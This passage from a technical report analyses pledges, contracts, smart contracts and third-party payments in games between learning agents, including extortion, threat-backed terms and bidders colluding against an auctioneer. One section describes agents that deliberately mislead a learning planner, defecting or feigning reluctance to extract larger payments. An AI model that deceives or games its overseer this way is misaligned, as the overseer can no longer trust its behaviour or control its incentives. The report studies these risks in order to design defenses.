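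Pledges can also create the threat described earlier for the one-sided-cost game, where the row player bound itself to play B. Suppose the row player pledges to pay the column player 3 if both play A and 1.5 if both play B. If the column player plays A, the row player now gets -3 from A and -2 from B, so it prefers B. It also prefers B if the column player plays B. Knowing this, the column player expects -2 from A and -1.5 from B, so it chooses B, and the row player ends up with 8.5. Total welfare rises to 7, the highest possible, so a researcher who measured only the total would count the pledges as a success, even though the column player is 1.5 worse off than if nobody had been able to pledge.

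Even the ability to make a credible promise can help an extortioner. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of ransomware, which works better if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment.

### When both sides can pledge

The column player in Chicken may be able to respond if it sees the pledge in time. It can pledge to return the 20, which restores the original game. It can also promise to pay the row player more than 10 if the column player swerves and the row player goes straight. That promise commits the column player to going straight, so the row player has to swerve. Making the last pledge of this kind is therefore an advantage.

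This defense fails if the row player can pledge to destroy the 20 instead of paying it to the column player, which economists call burning money, because the column player then has nothing to hand back. To make the row player swerve, the column player would have to pay it more than 9 and would end up below -7, so it does better to give in and get 0. A victim therefore has this defense if the enforcer carries out only transfers between agents, but loses it if the enforcer will carry out pledges to burn money.

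Suppose instead that both players pledge 20 at the same time, each to commit itself to going straight. Both then go straight and get -10. This is not an equilibrium, because either player would withdraw its pledge if it knew of the other's, but agents that learn by trying out pledges could crash this way many times.

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; published in *The Review of Economic Studies* in 2005) works out the general theory of simultaneous pledges. All players know the payoffs, and making an offer costs nothing. They announce binding offers, which may depend on everyone's actions, and then play the game with the offers in force. Jackson and Wilkie found that the outcome is often inefficient, because each player uses its offers to steer play toward what is best for itself. This contradicts the view, which many economists hold following Ronald Coase, that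 people in this position should bargain their way to an efficient outcome.

In one of their examples, two people can each contribute one unit to a public good. The first unit is worth 4 to each person, the second is worth 3, and each unit costs its contributor 5.

| Public good | Contribute | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 2, 2 | -1, 4 |
| **Keep** | 4, -1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each player pledges to pay the other slightly more than 2 for contributing. Both then contribute, the payments cancel, and each gets 2. But the row player can do better by pledging instead to return whatever the column player pays it for contributing, and to pay the column player slightly more than 1 for contributing alone. The row player now prefers to keep its unit, and the column player still prefers to contribute. The row player gets almost 3 and the column player barely more than 0, so total welfare is 3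 instead of 4.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the same maneuver would earn the row player slightly less than 2, which is no better than mutual cooperation. Two games with the same basic structure can therefore differ in whether simultaneous pledges can support the best outcome, depending on their exact payoffs.

*Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (2013) summarizes Jackson and Wilkie's test for two players. An equilibrium of the original game survives the introduction of pledges only if it gives each player at least its "solo payoff", which is what that player could guarantee itself if it alone could make pledges. In Asymmetric Chicken, each player's solo payoff is 2, but the two players' payoffs never total more than 3, so none of the game's original equilibria survives.

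Jackson and Wilkie show that even a game with an efficient equilibrium may have only inefficient ones once players can pledge. With pledges, efficiency fails for voluntary contributions to public goods and for firms that compete by choosing quantities, but holds in some versions of the tragedy of the commons and of price competition. Their results for three or more players are closer to the efficient outcome that Coase's argument predicts, probably because a player can cancel payments made to itself, as in the example above, but not payments that two others have promised each other.

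The order of pledges can also matter. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies games in which one player advises another and either can pledge payments. A shopkeeper might promise a refund if a product proves defective, or a customer might promise a technician a tip if a repair works. When adviser and customer pledge simultaneously, welfare can fall below that of every equilibrium without pledges, even if each pledge is strictly the best response to the other. If the adviser pledges first, welfare is at least what the best single action would give without any advice, but the most efficient outcome may be out of reach. If the customer pledges first, some equilibrium always achieves the highest possible welfare, but others may be worse than any equilibrium without pledges.

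### Payments between learning agents

Jackson and Wilkie's players reason perfectly about the effects of every pledge. Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, replace these players with learning programs. Each person chooses a payment policy for their agent, which states what it will pay the other agents after each outcome. The agents then play the game many times and learn from their rewards, including payments. Kolumbus and colleagues assume only that the agents have no regret in the long run, meaning that each does at least as well on average as it would have by always playing its best single action.

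In this Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the row player's owner tells its agent to pay the column player slightly more than 1 whenever the column player cooperates. The column player learns to cooperate and the row player defects, as happened when an LIO agent met an ordinary learner. After the payment, the row player gets almost 2 and the column player gets slightly more than 1, so both gain, but the row player gets nearly all of the gain.

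Kolumbus and colleagues also ask when one player would gain by paying for the outcome with the highest welfare. If that outcome is already an equilibrium, at least one player gains, and the cost per round approaches zero because the promised payments apply to moves that the agents soon stop making. If it is not an equilibrium, a player gains when

(rise in welfare) > sum over the other players of (best response payoff - current payoff),

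where "best response payoff" is the most that a player could get while everyone else plays their part in the target outcome.

Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails this test. It would raise welfare by 2, but the other player could get 3 by defecting against a cooperator, which is 2 more than its current payoff of 1. In the one-sided-cost game, the row player passes easily. Welfare would rise by 7, while the column player's best response to B gives it -2, which is 2 less than it gets now. The row player needs to pay only slightly more than 1 to make the column player choose B, and ends up with almost 9 while the column player gets about -2. The test depends only on what would stop the others from deviating, so a payment can pass it and raise welfare but still leave the agent that receives it worse off than before.

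Kolumbus and colleagues prove that if both owners in a two-player game can set payment policies, both players are at least as well off in every equilibrium as they would be without payments. A player that was worse off could have its agent return every payment it received and make no others, which would restore the original game. The proof covers only transfers, not burned money. It also assumes that the player being made worse off can make pledges of its own, which an agent without funds cannot do.

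They also show that in broad classes of games, some player gains by being the first to pay. If the learning agents in a market make no side payments, one of them will therefore probably start.

### Bidders who pay each other to lose

With more than two parties, a player cannot cancel the payments that others make among themselves. In Kolumbus and colleagues' main example, an auction, the seller loses out.

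In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose one bidder values the item at 10 and the other at 8. If both bid what the item is worth to them, the first wins at a price of 8, so it gains 2 and the auctioneer gets 8. Now the first bidder's owner adopts a payment policy with two parts:

- When its agent bids exactly 10, it pays the rival 0.1 if the rival bids zero.
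- When its agent bids anything else, it pays the rival 50.

The second part makes 10 the best bid for the first agent, whatever the rival does. The rival can win against a bid of 10 only by paying more than the item is worth to it, so it learns to bid zero and collect 0.1. After the early rounds, when the agents are still experimenting, the first agent wins every auction at a price of zero and keeps 9.9, and the auctioneer gets nothing.

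The pledged 50 is almost never paid, but the scheme depends on the pledge. Without it, the first agent would have no reason to settle on a bid of 10, because any bid would win at the same price against a rival that bids zero. If the first agent drifted down to low bids, the rival could start winning. As in Chicken, the pledge commits an agent to one action. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that such an arrangement can be very nearly an equilibrium for any number of bidders, as long as the two highest values differ.

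In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, collusion is less complete. If the two bidders value the item at 1 and 0.5, the stronger bidder's best one-sided promise is to pay its rival 0.25 whenever the rival bids zero. The stronger bidder's average gain rises from 0.5 to about 0.56, and the rival's rises from 0 to 0.25. Neither bids above 0.25, whereas the price without payments would be 0.5. The weaker bidder sometimes wins, which wastes up to 9% of the possible welfare, depending on the two values. Simulations of 100,000 auctions with a standard learning algorithm closely matched these predictions.

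Neither bidder is extorted here, and both would gladly sign a contract with the same terms. Giving a veto to everyone who pays or receives money would not help the auctioneer, who does neither.

### Commitments made by smart contract

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money automatically and that nobody can change once it is running. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an AI agent could commit to a conditional payment by writing and deploying one, and that the recipient could check the code. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) shows that such commitments can support efficient outcomes that would not otherwise be equilibria, especially in joint investments, where a program can hold deposits until everyone has paid in.

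Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, examine the risks of contracts that are more powerful than pledges to pay, because they can fix an agent's future actions and make them depend on which contracts other agents deploy. The paper calls a game resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can deploy such contracts, whatever the order in which they deploy them.

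In one example, the first player holds a coin and chooses whether to give it to the second, who can then set off a disaster that ruins them both. Without contracts, the first player keeps the coin because the threat of disaster is not credible. If the second player can deploy a contract that automatically triggers the disaster unless it gets the coin, the first player hands it over, so the game is not resilient.

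They then tested two published designs for escrow, a service that holds a buyer's money until a sale is complete. In the first design, both sides put down a deposit. Suppose the item is worth 10 to the buyer, the price is 6 and each deposit is 2. The buyer pays in 8 and the seller 2. If the buyer accepts the item, it gets 2 back and the seller gets 8. If the buyer disputes it, the program checks the item against a digital fingerprint that the seller published beforehand. The seller gets 8 if they match, the buyer gets 8 back if they do not, and the loser's deposit is gone either way.

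In the ordinary game, the seller sends the right item, the buyer accepts it, and the buyer gains 4. Now suppose the seller deploys a contract that commits it to sending the wrong item unless the buyer first commits to disputing the right one. If the buyer refuses, it receives the wrong item, disputes it, gets its money back and gains nothing. If the buyer agrees, it gets an item worth 10 and pays 8 in total, so it gains 2. The buyer therefore commits to making a false complaint and losing its deposit.

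The seller gets 8 either way, so the attack depends on the assumption that an agent with nothing to gain will choose to hurt the other. Landis and Schwartzbach therefore found more a design flaw than a profitable fraud, although a seller that could charge a fee for calling off the threat would have a motive to use it. The attack also requires the buyer to be able to deploy a contract, since otherwise the buyer cannot commit to the false complaint. A larger deposit would stop the attack in this simplified version, because the buyer would then prefer not to trade. It would not do so in the original design, where an extra option gives the seller a stronger threat.

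The second escrow design is resilient because it sends disputes to an outside arbiter that occasionally makes mistakes. A seller that forced the buyer to complain falsely would sometimes lose the case, so causing the dispute would cost it money. The two designs serve the same purpose, and nobody would notice the difference without checking for it. Landis and Schwartzbach give an efficient test for two-player games in which the players can see each other's moves, but they prove that the general problem is computationally intractable, so an enforcer cannot count on screening every commitment for hidden threats.

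Commitments can also help buyers or sellers gain at the expense of the other side of a market. In an earlier version of the work, *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023), one user gets its transaction processed for almost nothing and forces the others into a lottery for the remaining space. All the users gain at the expense of the miners, who process transactions and collect the fees. In *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024), Landis and Schwartzbach describe a seller that commits to undercutting any competitor that refuses to charge even more than it does. This eliminates competition, so the seller can charge the buyer the full value of the purchase. They thought the blockchains of the time were too limited to run this attack, but expected agents to use it if it became possible.

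### Giving the other agents a say

Jackson and Wilkie expected that where free pledging fails, institutions would emerge, such as limits on which contracts are allowed and binding decisions by third parties. One simple change is to require signatures. *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* reports that Ellingsen and Paltseva added a stage in which players decide whether to sign the proposed contracts. Their game always has efficient equilibria.

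*Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) addresses the maneuver from the public-goods example, where a player pays its partner to contribute and then keeps its own unit. A third party offers the agents a package of payments and the strategies they must follow, which each agent accepts or declines as a whole. In any finite game, such a package can make any welfare-maximizing outcome an equilibrium without outside money.

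Geffner and colleagues consider a vote after the pledges. Each player can vote to keep them or to void them all, and a single vote against is enough. In Chicken, the column player would void the pledge of 20. In the one-sided-cost game, the vote makes the following plan a subgame-perfect equilibrium:

1. The row player pledges to pay 6 at B/B, which changes the payoffs there from 10 and -3 to 4 and 3.
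2. If it has made exactly this pledge, both players vote to keep it and play B/B.
3. If it has made any other pledge, both vote to void it and play A/A, where each gets 0.

The row player gains 4 by following the plan and nothing by trying a smaller pledge. But the plan depends on how the votes work. If the row player offered 4 instead of 6, the column player would get 1 at B/B and would be better off keeping the pledge than voiding it. It votes against the pledge only because it expects the row player to do the same, so its own vote changes nothing. If the column player alone decided, it would accept any pledge slightly above 3, and the row player would take nearly the whole surplus, as the proposer of a contract does. The vote rules out threats made through pledges, but the payoffs of 4 and 3 come from what the players expect of each other.

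Geffner and colleagues think this power to void other people's binding promises is unrealistic in most settings, so they look for a procedure that works without it.

### Small pledges in rounds

In their alternative, the players pledge in rounds. In each round, a player may promise to pay other players, or to burn, at most a small fixed amount for each outcome. The pledges become public, and everyone votes on whether to hold another round. If anyone votes to stop, the players then play the game with every pledge made so far in force.

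With transfers capped at 1 per round, the one-sided-cost game takes six rounds, and the row player adds 1 to its pledge at B/B in each.

| Rounds completed | Row player at B/B | Column player at B/B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | -3 |
| 1 | 9 | -2 |
| 2 | 8 | -1 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |

They then stop and play B/B. If either player departs from this schedule, both vote to stop and play A/A. The cap ensures that they can always do this, because A/A remains an equilibrium after a pledge of 1. That pledge lowers the row player's payoff at A/A only to -1, still better than the -2 it would get by playing B against A. To bind itself to B, the row player would have to pledge more than 2 at A/A. In Chicken, the row player would need 12 rounds to bind itself to going straight, and the column player could end the process after the first round.

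The threat to return to A/A is not entirely convincing. After five rounds, B/B is already an equilibrium and would give the players 5 and 2. If the row player stopped there, both players would do better at B/B than at A/A, so the threat deters the row player from stopping only if each player expects the other to choose A.

The general theorem covers any finite game. Let u_i be player i's payoff in some equilibrium of the original game, and let W be the highest possible welfare. Choose any payoffs x_1, ..., x_n such that

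x_1 + ... + x_n = W, and x_i > u_i for every player i.

For some cap above zero, the game with rounds of pledges has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which each player i gets exactly x_i. This requires the starting equilibrium to be non-degenerate, meaning roughly that small changes in the payoffs shift it slightly instead of destroying it.

Most equilibria satisfy this condition, but no cap protects those that don't. In one of Geffner and colleagues' examples, both players get 5 in an equilibrium where the row player is indifferent between its action and another. Even the smallest pledge can break this indifference, letting the row player move play to an outcome where it gets 9 and the column player gets 2, then end the pledging before the column player can respond.

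The theorem also assumes that everyone knows all the payoffs, and it gives no practical formula for the cap. A smaller cap is safer but requires more rounds. The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but not that agents would reach it. Geffner and colleagues argue that bad outcomes should at least stay close to the original equilibria, because any player can stop the process after one round of small pledges.

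The theorem leaves the division of the surplus almost completely open. In the one-sided-cost game, payoffs of 6.99 and 0.01 satisfy it as well as 4 and 3 do. The players want different divisions and may fail to agree. Geffner and colleagues suggest fixing a default in advance, such as equal shares of the surplus, but somebody has to choose the default.

As with contracts, the division also depends on which equilibrium the players expect without a deal. In Chicken, if the row player would go straight without a deal, it would get 2 and the column player 0. Both do better if they swap roles and the column player pays the row player 1.5, which gives them 2.5 and 0.5. If they start from the other equilibrium, they have nothing to bargain over. The row player swerves in both cases, but it gets 2.5 in the first and 1 in the second. An agent that expects rounds of pledging therefore has a reason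 to establish its preferred equilibrium before they begin.

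## Third parties that pay with their own money, and what neutrality means

In most of the arrangements so far, the agents supplied the money, and one of them wrote the terms or made the pledge. If an outsider pays instead, no agent controls the payments, so no agent can use them to exploit another. The cost to the outsider can be surprisingly low, but the outsider's own aims now matter.

### Promises that never fall due

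*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz 2011, first presented in 2003) studies an outsider who can influence a game only by promising the agents extra payments that depend on what they all do. The outsider cannot change the rules, forbid actions or fine anyone, but the agents trust it to pay. It assumes only that agents avoid dominated actions, where one action dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better. A set of promises is a k-implementation of an outcome if it leads such agents to that outcome and costs the outsider at most k.

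In their opening example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 if it has the fast one to itself and 4 if it has the slow one to itself. Sharing halves these payoffs to 3 and 2. The outsider wants the agents to split up, so it promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose fast, and agent 2 10 if both choose slow. Agent 1 now does better with fast whether agent 2 chooses fast (13 against 4) or slow (6 against 2). Agent 2 does better with slow whether agent 1 chooses fast (4 against 3) or slow (12 against 6). Agent 1 therefore chooses fast and agent 2 chooses slow, so the outsider owes neither payment.

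For any target outcome z in a finite game, the lowest possible cost is

k(z) = sum over all agents i of (i's best payoff when the others play their part in z - i's payoff at z).

Suppose the outsider pays agents only for playing their part in z. When all the others play their parts, the payment to an agent must cover what it would gain by deviating. The outsider can promise whatever is needed to keep an agent playing its part when others deviate, because those cases never arise and those payments never fall due. The cost is therefore zero exactly when no agent gains by deviating from z while the others play their parts, which means that z is a Nash equilibrium.

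An outsider can therefore choose between the two equilibria of Asymmetric Chicken for free. To get the better one, it promises the row player 3 if both swerve and the column player 11 if both go straight. The row player then always prefers to swerve and the column player always prefers to go straight, which gives a welfare of 3. With different promises, the outsider could bring about the row player's preferred equilibrium, also for free.

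These results assume that the outsider sees every agent's action. Private information can make a target unreachable at any price. In one of Monderer and Tennenholtz's examples, the right action depends on a signal that only the agents receive. The outsider would have to pay at least 7 more for one action than for the other after one signal, and at least 1 less after another. Because the outsider can't see the signal, no single set of promises works.

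### The price of cooperation

Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not an equilibrium, so the outsider has to pay for it. Each agent would gain 3 - 2 = 1 by defecting against a cooperator, so the minimum cost is 1 per agent, or 2 in all. The outsider could promise an agent 1 for cooperating with a cooperator and 2 for cooperating with a defector:

| Prisoner's Dilemma with promises | Cooperate | Defect |
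|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now never worse than defecting, and it is better if the partner defects. The third party never has to pay the promised 2, but without the promise, mutual defection would also remain an equilibrium, and learning agents could get stuck there. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point with a slightly different version of the game.

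Cooperation raises the agents' welfare from 2 to 4, and the outsider spends 2 to achieve this. If the outsider values a unit of their welfare as much as a unit of its own money, it only breaks even. The agents receive the payments, so the money isn't wasted, but the outsider has to pay in every round.

The contract with a fine of 1.5 costs an outsider nothing, because the agents pay no fines once they cooperate, whereas an outsider who offers rewards has to pay them every time. But the agents have to agree to the fine, and an outsider can promise rewards without anyone's consent.

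### A planner that learns what to pay

Monderer and Tennenholtz's outsider knows the game and calculates in advance what payments to promise. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) replaces this outsider with a planner that learns alongside the agents. The planner observes the agents' actions and rewards or penalizes them, aiming to maximize their total reward from the game itself.

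Its payments do not enter this sum directly. They affect it only by changing what the agents learn, so the planner has to look one learning step ahead. Let φ_i be the numbers that define agent i's policy and W the agents' welfare. The planner estimates welfare after the next step as

W(φ) + sum over all i of (agent i's next change in φ_i) × (effect of φ_i on W).

The planner then adjusts its payments to increase this estimate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the payment for cooperating must exceed the payment for defecting by more than 1. LIO agents learn to pay each other this way too, but each does so for its own benefit, whereas the planner does so to raise the agents' welfare.

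Baumann and colleagues tested the planner with pairs of simple learners that began by cooperating 25% of the time. Each agent received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. After 4,000 episodes they switched the planner off and let the agents learn for another 4,000. The table shows how likely both agents were to cooperate.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
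| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 episodes after switch-off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

Cooperation outlasted the planner only in Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. In Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator, so agents went back to defecting. The intermediate figure for Chicken varied widely between runs. It may partly reflect a slower return to defecting, since agents gained only 0.5 from defecting in Chicken, compared with 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

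In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner also learned to save money. At first it rewarded cooperation, which was cheap while cooperation was rare. Once the agents usually cooperated, it switched to penalizing defection, and its payments shrank towards zero. This was possible only because it could fine agents without their consent.

When Baumann and colleagues allowed the planner only to move reward between the agents, mutual cooperation fell to 91.4% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 69.2% in Stag Hunt, but stayed at 98.9% in Chicken. The Stag Hunt runs varied so much that the average probably combines complete successes with complete failures. Redistribution is poorly suited to Stag Hunt because the planner needs to make mutual cooperation more attractive and mutual defection less attractive, and both outcomes already give the two agents the same reward.

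These results rely on the planner knowing exactly how payments affect the agents. When it had to estimate those effects from play, mutual cooperation reached only 61.3% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the planner paid out over four times as much per round.

### Principals that learn contracts

Unlike the planner, a principal that pays for results usually wants something for itself and can't impose fines. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives a small example in which the principal can't see what the agent does. The agent chooses between an easy action, which is free and succeeds 10% of the time, and a hard one, which costs it 0.8 and succeeds 90% of the time. Success is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the principal.

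The principal has to pay 1 for success. The agent then expects 0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1 from the hard action and 0.1 from the easy one, so it is just willing to choose the hard one. The principal keeps 0.5 on average. If the principal could see the agent's choice, it would pay 0.8 for the hard action and leave the agent with no surplus. The agent gets a share of the surplus only because its effort is hidden.

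Suppose there are two such tasks in a row. If the principal offers the same contract twice, it expects 1 in total and the agent expects 0.2. But if the principal can commit to paying nothing for the second task when the first fails, it needs to pay only 0.9 for success in the first. The principal then expects 1.04 and the agent 0.1. The principal gains by threatening to withdraw a contract it would otherwise want to offer, so the new terms are threat-backed, although the agent still does better than with no principal. The paper's method looks for subgame-perfect equilibria, which rule out this threat.

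With several agents, the paper uses a benevolent principal that tries to maximize their welfare and, secondarily, to spend little. The researchers tested it in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. Each agent gets 1 for a coin of its own color and 0.2 for a coin of the other color, so the pair does best if each collects only its own color. The principal first learned its payments with access to the agents' learning. The researchers then trained new agents from scratch under those payments.

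On a 7-by-7 grid, the new agents came close to the best possible welfare and followed the principal's recommendations in 80% to 90% of states. The payments came to just over 30% of the welfare the agents earned. A simpler scheme with the same budget, which paid out a fixed proportion of rewards, did much worse because it overpaid in some situations and underpaid in others. On a 3-by-3 grid, however, the learned payments did no better than the fixed proportion. The agents found policies that earned them 5% to 10% more than following the recommendations, and the researchers had to add payments to get them to comply.

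Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, does not give the principal access to the agent's learning. The principal first finds out which payments change the agent's behavior, then uses those payments to steer the agent. Helou proves that the average shortfall from the best possible welfare shrinks to zero over time if the agent learns reasonably well and does not explore too erratically.

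### Three meanings of "neutral"

People often call a good third party neutral, which can mean that it carries out terms exactly as written, gives every agent's interests equal weight, or has no stake in the outcome. The third parties in this report differ on all three.

| | Carries out terms as written | Weighs agents equally | Has no stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mediator** | Only if its plan is fixed in advance | Among delegators, but not outsiders | Yes |
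| **Enforcer** | Yes | Does not weigh them | Yes, unless it earns fees |
| **Planner** | No, it revises them as it learns | Yes | Nearly, but it prefers to spend less |
| **Self-interested principal** | Yes | No | No |

The mediator entry describes the benevolent kind that Ivanov and colleagues trained. A mediator owned by one of the agents, or by a company that profits from certain outcomes, could fail on all three counts. Monderer and Tennenholtz's outsider has to keep its promises, because its power comes only from its reliability, but they allow it to act either for the community or for itself.

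None of these kinds of neutrality is enough to prevent extortion. An enforcer that carries out terms exactly as written will enforce the row player's pledge of 20 in Chicken. Giving agents equal weight does not prevent lopsided terms, because a sum of payoffs counts a unit of reward the same whoever receives it. The contract that Molina Concha and colleagues found, for example, leaves the cleaners with a tiny share. An enforcer with no stake has one less reason to take sides, but it also has no reason to notice that one agent is extorting another.

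A third party can also be neutral in applying its contracts because it has a stake of its own. A self-interested principal that depends on repeat business has a good reason to honor its contracts exactly, while a planner that cares about welfare has a reason to depart from its announced terms when they turn out badly. Agents that expect such departures may stop relying on the terms.

### Can agents extort the payer?

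An outside payer, too, gives agents an incentive to take up a harmful habit in order to be paid to stop. Under the minimum-cost formula, the outsider pays each agent exactly what it would gain by deviating, so agents with a greater temptation earn more. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma can spend 0.5 on something that raises its gain from defecting against a cooperator from 1 to 2. The outsider then has to pay it 2 instead of 1, which leaves the agent 0.5 better off after its spending.

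A payer that judges from behavior how tempted an agent is to defect is easier to fool, because the agent only has to act as if it were hard to persuade. Baumann and colleagues note that agents may have an incentive to conceal their inner workings, and Helou describes related research in which agents deliberately mislead a principal that is learning about them. The learners in Baumann and colleagues' experiments were too simple to try this, but an agent that understood how the planner learned might defect just often enough to keep the planner rewarding cooperation.

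The best defense against agents that defect to get larger payments later is to fix the payments in advance, regardless of past behavior. If defecting gains an agent 1, and the outsider promises every agent 1.1 for each cooperative move and will not renegotiate, an agent that defects to look reluctant loses 0.1 each time and gains nothing later. The outsider needs to know roughly how much agents gain by defecting so that it can offer enough to secure cooperation without overpaying everyone.

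The outsider must also be willing to let cooperation fail, which is harder if it cares about the agents. How much an agent can extract depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent that cooperates adds 1 to welfare and needs a payment of 1, so an outsider that weighs welfare and money equally has no reason to offer more. In the one-sided-cost game, B/B adds 7 to welfare, so the column player could demand up to 4 more than its cost of 3 and the outsider would still rather pay than lose the deal.

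Monderer and Tennenholtz point out that agents can also collude against the outsider. In their example with the two providers, the agents get 10 in total by splitting up. If both choose fast, they get 6 from the game and 10 from the outsider, so agent 1 would benefit from paying agent 2 to choose fast. The outsider can prevent this by promising less. Promising 1.1 to agent 1 and 4.1 to agent 2 still makes splitting up the better choice for each of them, but colluding would now earn them at most 8.1 in total. Smaller promises also limit the outsider's loss if a mistake or system failure leads to an outcome it never expected to pay for.

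### Can the payer extort the agents?

A planner that can both reward and penalize agents can also extort them. It doesn't have to announce a threat, because agents learn by trial and error to avoid its penalties, as with the fines between agents described earlier. People sometimes call this implicit extortion. The planner needs the fewest payments and penalties if it rewards the behavior it wants while that behavior is rare, then penalizes deviations once it is common. Baumann and colleagues' planner learned this same sequence to improve the agents' welfare. If its goal were its own income instead, the same learning rule could teach agents to hand over their rewards.

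One reply is that a planner that counts only the agents' welfare has no reason to take anything from them. This reply is convincing in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents cooperate because the planner deliberately made defecting worse, which fits the definition of a threat-backed term, but each gets 2 instead of the 1 it would get without the planner.

The reply fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Sacrifice, where welfare is highest, at 5, when agent 2 sacrifices itself and gets 0. A planner that maximizes welfare would penalize agent 2 for doing anything else. A penalty slightly above 3 is enough, and the planner never has to impose it once agent 2 has learned to sacrifice itself. Agent 2 then gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get under mutual defection. A mediator could not bring this about, because agent 2 would refuse to delegate, but agent 2 cannot refuse the planner. Baumann and colleagues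 tested only symmetric games in which mutual cooperation was best for the pair, so this problem could not arise in their experiments.

A stronger reply is to forbid penalties, as Monderer and Tennenholtz and *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* do. The outsider then has to pay agent 2 for what it gives up by cooperating. The cheapest method is to let agent 1 defect, as it does anyway, and pay agent 2 1 unit, the amount it would get by defecting too. Welfare rises from 2 to 5 at a cost of 1, and agent 2 is no worse off.

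But promises to one agent can still hurt another. In the one-sided-cost game, the formula gives a cost of only 1 for B/B, the amount the column player would gain by switching to A when the row player plays B. The outsider pays the column player 1 at B/B and promises each player 3 for playing B if the other plays A.

| One-sided-cost game with promises | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | -2, 1 |
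| **B** | 1, -2 | 10, -2 |

B is now the row player's better choice whatever the column player does, and the column player's best response is also B. Welfare before the payment rises from 0 to 7, but the column player ends up with -2, even though the outsider has only offered money. The outsider's promise to the row player made A a bad choice for the column player, just as the row player's own pledges did earlier.

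The outsider can avoid this by paying the column player 3 at B/B instead of 1, which brings that player back to 0. The payment is still less than half the welfare gain of 7, but an outsider that seeks only the cheapest promises will not choose it.

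## Which terms an enforcer could refuse, and what refusal costs

An enforcer that contributes no money can still protect agents by refusing to carry out certain terms. Four possible rules for refusal differ in what the enforcer must know and which kinds of extortionate terms they stop.

| Rule | What the enforcer must know | Lopsided terms | Threat-backed terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transfer cap** | The size of every payment | Stops excessive demands, but not meagre offers | Stops only threats that need a large pledge |
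| **Guaranteed share of the surplus** | Every agent's payoff with and without the deal | Stops them | Stops them reliably only if it ignores the effect of the threat on refusal payoffs |
| **No payment for abstaining from harm** | What an agent would do if it could demand nothing | Allows them | Stops those where the contract reveals the harm |
| **Baseline fixed before bargaining** | What each agent would get with no contracts or pledges | Allows them | Stops those that leave an agent below the baseline |

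### Transfer caps

A cap on payments is the easiest rule to apply, because the enforcer only has to add them up. In the one-sided-cost game, a deal to play B/B needs a payment between 3 and 10. A cap below 3 blocks the deal, so welfare stays at 0 instead of rising to 7.

A cap of 6 allows the deal and limits what the column player can demand. If the column player writes the contract, it can charge only 6 instead of 10, which leaves it with 3 and the row player with 4. If the row player writes the contract, the cap makes no difference, because the row player would offer barely more than 3 anyway and keep almost 7.

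The contract families that Christoffersen and colleagues tested have the same one-sided effect. In Cleanup, the other agents could pay an agent between 0 and 0.2 for each piece of waste it removed. The upper limit restricts what a cleaner can charge, but the lower limit of 0 lets a proposer that wants the river cleaned offer as little as the cleaner will accept.

A cap also has to cover every way of paying. Otherwise, the column player could charge 6 for playing B and another 4 as a signing payment. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) uses a board game in which a player scores 20 points for reaching a goal and 5 for each colored chip it has left. On some boards, one player can reach the goal alone and the other needs its help. One type of contract lets a player promise the other up to 20 points. The stronger player could still get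 around this limit by also asking for chips, because players with a contract can still trade as usual.

Caps can stop some pledges from working as threats. A cap of 10 would prevent the threat in Asymmetric Chicken. In the one-sided-cost game, however, a pledge just above 2 is enough to bind the row player to B, while the deal requires a payment of at least 3. A single cap low enough to prevent the threat would therefore block the deal, unless the agents could build up their payments in rounds. The enforcer could set one cap for pledges and a higher one for contracts that both agents sign.

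### A guaranteed share

The enforcer could prevent very low offers by requiring that each agent get at least a quarter of the surplus. In the one-sided-cost game, the surplus is 7, so each agent must get at least 1.75 and the payment must be between 4.75 and 8.25. Whoever writes the contract still gains from proposing it, and welfare still rises to 7.

This rule requires far more information than a cap. If the enforcer has to ask the agents for their payoffs, they have a reason to lie. If the column player claims to lose 5 from B/B instead of 3, the surplus appears to be 5 and the minimum payment rises from 4.75 to 6.25. If the column player claims a loss of 6 and the row player claims a gain of only 5, B/B appears to produce a net loss of 1, and the deal no longer seems worthwhile.

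The rule also depends on when the enforcer measures the refusal payoffs. If the row player has already bound itself to B, refusing leaves each player with -2, so the surplus appears to be 11. A quarter of that is 2.75, which guarantees the column player only 0.75 instead of 1.75. If the guaranteed share were 10%, a deal could pass the test and still leave the column player with -0.9.

### Payments for not doing harm

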